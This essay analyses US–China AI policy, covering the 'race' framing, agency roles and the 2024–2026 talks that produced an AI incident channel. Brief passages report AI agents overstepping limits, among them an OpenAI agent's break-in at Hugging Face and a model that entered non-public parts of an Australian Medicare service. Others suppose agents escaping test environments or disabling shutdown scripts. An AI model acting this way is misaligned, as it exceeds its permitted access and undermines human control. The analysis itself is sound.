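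The American counterpart to the censorship charge is that officials invoke national security to avoid regulating AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for a bargain in which the country gives up oversight now to gain a lead over its rival and promises to deal with the risks once it has won. Senator Ted Cruz described the approach in 2025 as outracing China instead of burdening developers with "European-style regulations".

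Abiri argues that the bargain pays off only if three things are true:

- A lead in AI lasts. Abiri says it doesn't, because the measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.
- Regulation slows companies down a lot. Abiri replies that clear rules can help them, since uncertainty about liability also discourages investment.
- Getting there faster makes the country safer. Abiri thinks the reverse, because weaker oversight makes disinformation, biological weapons and loss of control more likely.

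The companies have an obvious interest in the bargain. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the AI Action Plan, and used the rivalry to argue for measures including faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

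Part of Abiri's case is out of date. The two percent figure comes from early 2025, and by 2026 Chinese executives were warning of a widening gap. A lead may be worth more than Abiri allowed, at least for a while. Abiri's third objection doesn't depend on the size of the gap, and an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of accident it predicts.

The stronger reply to the charge is that officials have also used national security to justify rules. Biden's officials cited it for export controls on chips, which Nvidia opposed, and Trump's officials cited it in 2026 for testing models before release. Some people who talk about a race with China also believe what they say. The charge is therefore more accurate about how companies and some politicians used the argument in 2025 than about what the argument means.

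The United States led China in AI under both Biden and Trump, but the two administrations drew opposite conclusions about chips and safeguards. This counts against the idea that position in the race explains American priorities. According to Transformer, Biden's advisers feared that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage, so they tried to hold China back. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close and wanted the world to run on American technology, so they favoured selling more of it.

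### Is it a race at all?

Critics also say the race framing misrepresents China. The AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the new Five-Year Plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes Chinese media figures, scientists and policy experts who doubt that AI will bring the growth its promoters expect, and says that American accounts of the race often overlook them.

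Lu Chuanying of Tongji University makes a similar case in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). Lu says the United States concentrates its resources on the most capable models, while China tries to spread AI through the economy like a utility. The American path may bring faster breakthroughs but is hard to change if the technology hits a limit. The Chinese path is steadier but harder to coordinate, and nobody can say when it will produce a breakthrough.

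On this account, each government worries about the risks its own AI strategy exposes it to. The United States relies on a few frontier models, so it worries that they will be stolen and that it will lose its lead. China is putting AI into factories and offices across the country, so it worries about jobs, content and reliability. The idea is attractive, but it doesn't explain why China's framework devotes so much space to models that escape control.

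The race framing may also be self-fulfilling. In July 2025, the White House published an AI plan that opened with a race for "global dominance". The American researcher Samm Sacks, who was at a meeting in Shanghai when the plan came out, told Transformer that a participant said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails.

The critics have interests of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. ChinAI's newsletter *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which accuses Anthropic of religious certainty about China, responds to a paper in which the company called for tighter chip controls. In the Tsinghua collection, Xiao Qian complains of "excessive securitisation" in Washington and, as a Chinese scholar, has good reason to want looser controls on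 exports to China.

Xiao's complaint could also apply to Beijing. Singer and Sheehan mention reports that some DeepSeek employees have had to hand over their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua volume, concedes that neither military is willing to look weak in AI. The Party journal *Qiushi* has warned of an intelligence explosion, so we can no longer assume that Beijing sees AI only as a technology like electricity.

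### Who holds the pen?

Agencies tend to write about the dangers they already handle. In China, the Ministry of State Security writes about spies and the human resources ministry writes about jobs. The US National Security Agency judges models by their hacking ability.

The agency leading China's AI policy has changed over time. According to Singer and Sheehan, the Ministry of Science and Technology ran policy from 2017, when the aim was investment. The CAC, which began as a manager of online content, took over during the crackdown and wrote rules about content. After ChatGPT, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, became more important. It was the second of seven agencies to sign the 2023 chatbot rules, after the CAC. Chinese officials care about the order of signatures because it is one measure of an agency's influence and can affect its budget.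 The NDRC has compared AI to the steam engine, which suggests that it views AI in terms of economic development more than content control.

This explains some of the differences inside each government, but it doesn't easily account for TC260, which wrote both a chatbot standard that puts political content first and a framework that warns about loss of control. The committee wrote the standard for inspectors to enforce and the framework to guide policy, so the difference presumably doesn't reflect a change of mind.

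NIST wrote the US risk guidance under both Biden and Trump, so a change of agency didn't cause the 2025 shift in how the US framed AI risk. In both countries, political leaders can change which risks an agency focuses on or give the job to a different agency. Their priorities often determine which agency writes the guidance, and that agency then shapes the details.

### Who is meant to read it?

Governments also write differently for different readers. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic text from 2023, stresses that no country should be left behind, a message for developing countries. Guo and Zhang used it as evidence of how Beijing governs AI. Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each government tells people at home. Including or excluding such texts could affect the results of either study.

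The two governments face publics with very different views of AI. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents said AI did more good than harm, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans. An American politician who talks about scams, children and electricity bills is addressing voters who are already uneasy. A Chinese official has less need to reassure people, and trying to reassure them might make them anxious.

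The poll is hard to interpret, however. Asterisk notes that many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and that enthusiasm for AI can look the same as fear of being left behind. If Sheehan is right that anxiety over jobs is rising, the official optimism may be partly an attempt to calm people. China's public documents would then be a poor guide to how worried its leaders are.

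Beijing's talk of catastrophic risk is probably not just for foreigners, though some of it is published in English. Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks, and *Qiushi* published a warning about human survival for Party officials, who would gain nothing from one meant to impress diplomats.

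## What happened when the two governments talked about AI risk?

The talks have produced two promises so far. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The governments have not published rules for the channel.

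Each government gives its own account of a meeting, and the two accounts often name different dangers.

| Meeting | Danger in the American account | Danger in the Chinese account | What both confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions and pressure | AI brings risks as well as opportunities |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Powerful models in the hands of non-state actors | None named | The governments would talk about AI |
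| New York, 20 September 2026 | AI incidents that could affect national security | None named | They had discussed AI |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Unspecified risks and incidents | Misuse of AI and loss of human control | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | AI that takes major military action by itself | Security risks and loss of human control | Humans should stay in control |

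### Geneva: each side complains about the other

Biden and Xi agreed to the first talks on AI in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held them in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the country's science, industry and planning agencies played only supporting roles. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as with earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of security risks.

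Both sides called the meeting constructive. Adrienne Watson, the National Security Council's spokesperson, complained of Chinese misuse of AI but didn't elaborate (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). According to Geopolitechs, she probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese complaint about "restrictions and pressure" is easier to interpret, because Washington had limited exports of advanced chips since 2022 and Biden had ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI in August 2023.

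The meeting produced no joint statement and no project. Geopolitechs adds that after Trump returned to office, his administration showed little interest in AI safety talks for more than a year and dealt with Beijing mostly over chips.

### Beijing: keeping models from non-state actors

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and governance for the good of the international community, but did not mention any dangers.

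The White House hadn't formally announced the dialogue at that point, so the American account came from television interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less sure, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to put them on "when we are competing with each other".

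Two rivals can easily discuss the danger from terrorists and criminals because neither has to accuse the other. But keeping models away from these groups would burden China more than the US, since Chinese companies depend on open-weight releases. Bessent seemed to have this in mind in October when, in the words of The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026), he credited China with a "sudden epiphany" about the risks of its open-source AI. Chinese officials have not described their thinking that way, though TC260 warns about open models in its latest framework.

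### New York and Washington: a channel with two names

On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). Xinhua mentioned only issues "relating to AI". The Chinese Commerce Ministry later called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

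Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later. This time the two accounts were almost identical. Both announced a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits", another exchange by or in November, and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed AI seventh of the eight items.

The two governments' accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) states that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout and mentions no such agreement. Xi may have accepted Trump's preferred term in conversation, but the Chinese government hasn't adopted it.

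Trump's name for AI could cause misunderstandings later. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, whereas Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. An American official who used the older meaning might think an "SI incident" had to involve an extraordinarily powerful model, while a Chinese official reading "AI incident" might include an ordinary chatbot.

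Xi also spoke of the "misuse" of AI, a word Washington had used against China in Geneva. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he said in the White House talks that the two countries should prevent the misuse of AI together and draw on their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other. He didn't say who was misusing it. Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the point about misuse in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

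It isn't clear how firm the agreement on the channel was. Brown (2026), published a week after the summit, was headlined *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, which suggests the US was still planning to propose it. The two leaders probably agreed on the idea and left the details for later.

### Shenzhen, and the missing November meeting

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the arrangement included neither topic, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

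Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts Trump's opposition to global regulation with Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on security risks. Bessent then announced the understanding about humans in military decisions, which the Chinese account doesn't include.

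Bessent also returned to blaming China, at least in part. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, AsiaOne reported. The American complaint had shifted from the Chinese state's use of AI, the subject in Geneva, to models built by Chinese companies.

It is uncertain whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments hadn't announced a separate date for the dialogue. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would advance it, so officials may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. In that case, the dialogue was one item on the two presidents' agenda rather than the planned meeting for specialists to compare testing methods.

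Trump's mention of "joint guardrails" later that month doesn't settle the question. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Why the treasury secretary does the talking

Finance and trade officials probably took over because they already had talks that worked. Bessent and He had been negotiating over tariffs since 2025, and the New York meeting was their eighth round. Adding AI to the agenda was easier than reviving the Geneva format, especially since the National Security Council, which had helped lead the Geneva talks, lost many of its staff in 2025. Both negotiators also have direct access to their presidents.

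The change of officials affects which dangers the two governments discuss. Bessent has compared AI incidents with other cross-border activity that governments should make more transparent, as a finance official might talk about a failing bank. That approach suits cyberattacks by criminals and accidents that spread from one country to the other much better than it suits surveillance, and the American account of the September summit no longer included the complaint about China's own misuse of AI.

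Biological weapons are also a poor fit for treasury officials. They can see why a hacked payment system matters to them, but judging whether a model helps someone make a pathogen takes a different kind of expert. Military AI partly has a separate channel, since the two armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Even so, the treasury secretary was the one who told the public about the November military understanding.

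Another consequence is that AI safety is now discussed alongside tariffs and export controls, by negotiators whose job is to trade concessions. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion of alerts. Bessent doesn't set chip controls anyway, because the Commerce Department writes the rules, and he has publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over them.

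### What an incident channel needs

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. A better model may be the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments negotiated within months of the Chernobyl disaster. The United States and China have both joined it. The convention defines the accidents it covers, requires each country to name a contact point available at all hours, and expects a country that reports an accident to answer follow-up questions from affected countries.

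An AI channel would need all of that, and the two governments would also have to agree on what kind of incident they were dealing with. In a variation on the bank rumour, an American company's chatbot wrongly tells Chinese-speaking users in California that a bank in Guangzhou has stopped paying out deposits. They forward screenshots to relatives in China, and by the afternoon people are queuing outside several branches.

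An American official would probably not report the Guangzhou case. The model made something up, which is on NIST's list of risks, but nobody hacked anything or lost control of the system. The company would correct the answer and perhaps apologise. If a Chinese chatbot did the same to an American bank, a Chinese official who learned of it would recognise an incident, because Beijing's categories include false information that disturbs public order. He might still be too embarrassed to report it. In the Guangzhou case, Beijing might well want to know why Washington had kept quiet.

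Bessent's proposal covered incidents that could affect national security. This doesn't settle the bank case, because Xi's concept of national security is so broad. The two sides could instead agree on a definition by listing a few events that both already worry about. The list would include an agent breaking into a computer system in the other country and the theft of a model built for hacking. It could leave out rumours without either side having to change its view of them.

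During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. Had the service belonged to a Chinese ministry, a reporting threshold based on damage would have kept the incident out of the channel, while one based on unauthorised access would have included it. Access seems the better test for a channel meant to prevent misunderstandings, because the ministry's engineers would see the intrusion long before anyone knew how much harm it had done, though this test would also produce many more alerts.

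The nuclear convention is also vague on this point, because it applies when a release of radiation "could be significant" for another country's safety. But other countries can measure radiation that crosses a border, and Sweden detected the Chernobyl disaster before the Soviet government admitted it. China has no instrument that can show when a model in California has escaped its test environment.

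Each government needs named staff who can answer at any hour, understand a description of a runaway agent and know whom to alert. Neither has said publicly who that would be. These staff would also depend on companies to report incidents before they could pass on a warning. Australia's government didn't learn of the Medicare intrusion until September, though Australia is an American ally. A rival could hardly expect faster news unless companies had to tell their own government quickly.

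The two countries already have military phone lines, but these have failed when one side didn't want to talk. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A useful rule would require each side to reply within, say, an hour, even if only to say "we are looking into it".

Even a prompt reply may be hard to believe. Suppose Chinese engineers find an American agent inside a power company's network, and Washington reports that it escaped from a laboratory and that the developer has shut it down. Beijing couldn't tell from the message alone whether this was true, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. To be convincing, Washington might have to share logs of what the agent did, and these could reveal how the model works and which weaknesses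 it found. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, has warned that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that don't give away sensitive details, though distrust could hinder those too.

### Experts who meet without their governments

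People outside government could do some of the drafting. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In 2023, staff from American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, met Chinese experts privately in Geneva, before the two governments held talks there. A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At its September 2024 meeting in Venice, two years before Trump and Xi agreed on a channel, participants called for emergency preparedness agreements between countries that would include incident reporting.

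Officials may not have taken the idea from the scientists. But unofficial participants can argue about definitions for years without anyone treating a concession as national policy, and both governments can use the results when they need them. Unofficial meetings have continued. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a Brookings discussion about the official dialogue in October, and a Chinese AI safety group visited the San Francisco Bay Area in November.

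These meetings attract people who already think the two countries should cooperate, so agreement among them is poor evidence that a Commerce Department official or a Chinese general would agree.

### China's plans for global rules

Beijing wants more than a bilateral channel. In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi called for a central role for the United Nations and for rules based on broad consensus. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the Foreign Ministry again called for international cooperation on AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026).

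The plan appeals to China because developing countries have a majority at the UN, and many of them want cheap access to AI more than they want limits on it. The Biden administration was willing to accept some of this. China co-sponsored a nonbinding American resolution on trustworthy AI at the General Assembly in March 2024, and the United States supported a Chinese one, also nonbinding, on access to AI that July.

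Trump's officials reject global governance of AI. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. The administration accepts a phone line to Beijing because the line leaves both governments otherwise free to act as they like. Xi presumably sees it as a first step toward global governance.

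### Are the talks really about chips?

Sceptics in Washington suspect that Beijing talks about safety to get better chips. Some evidence supports this. The Chinese delegation used the Geneva meeting to protest against American restrictions, and Xi's remark in September about not guarding against each other can be read as a polite request to lift them. If the United States comes to see China as a partner in managing AI, it becomes a little harder to argue that China shouldn't have the chips.

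If that was the plan, it hasn't worked. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. According to Bessent, the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is still Nvidia's H200, which he called second tier. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a hand-holding, upbeat summit that left the disputes over chips and export controls unchanged.

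China has also had more success loosening US export controls on chips through bargaining over trade and minerals than through talks about AI. In July 2025 Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, and Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. Trump approved sales of the H200 that December, months before the new AI dialogue began. Bessent reports few Chinese orders for the H200, which he attributes to China's effort to build its own chips.

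Chinese officials would object to the suspicion because they consider the export controls an AI risk in their own right. In 2024, TC260 listed foreign restrictions on chips and software among the risks to AI safety, and Xi's 2023 initiative opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. If hospitals and power companies come to depend on AI, a foreign government that can cut off the hardware can seriously harm them. Beijing may also find it odd to discuss what Bessent called "common threats" with a government that has spent four years trying to slow China's AI industry.

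This is a correct account of a supply risk, and the American government has a similar worry about its own dependence on Chinese minerals. But it doesn't show that the controls make AI systems more dangerous. A shortage of chips can delay a model, but it won't make the model disable a shutdown script. American officials would add that the same chips can train systems for the Chinese military.

The stronger case for talking anyway doesn't require either side to make concessions on chips. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that an AI notification mechanism would set a precedent for other countries. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in September but valued the new working groups, which might stop a dispute from escalating. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, eight months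 after the Cuban missile crisis, when they shared an understanding of what a nuclear missile was but disagreed about almost everything else.
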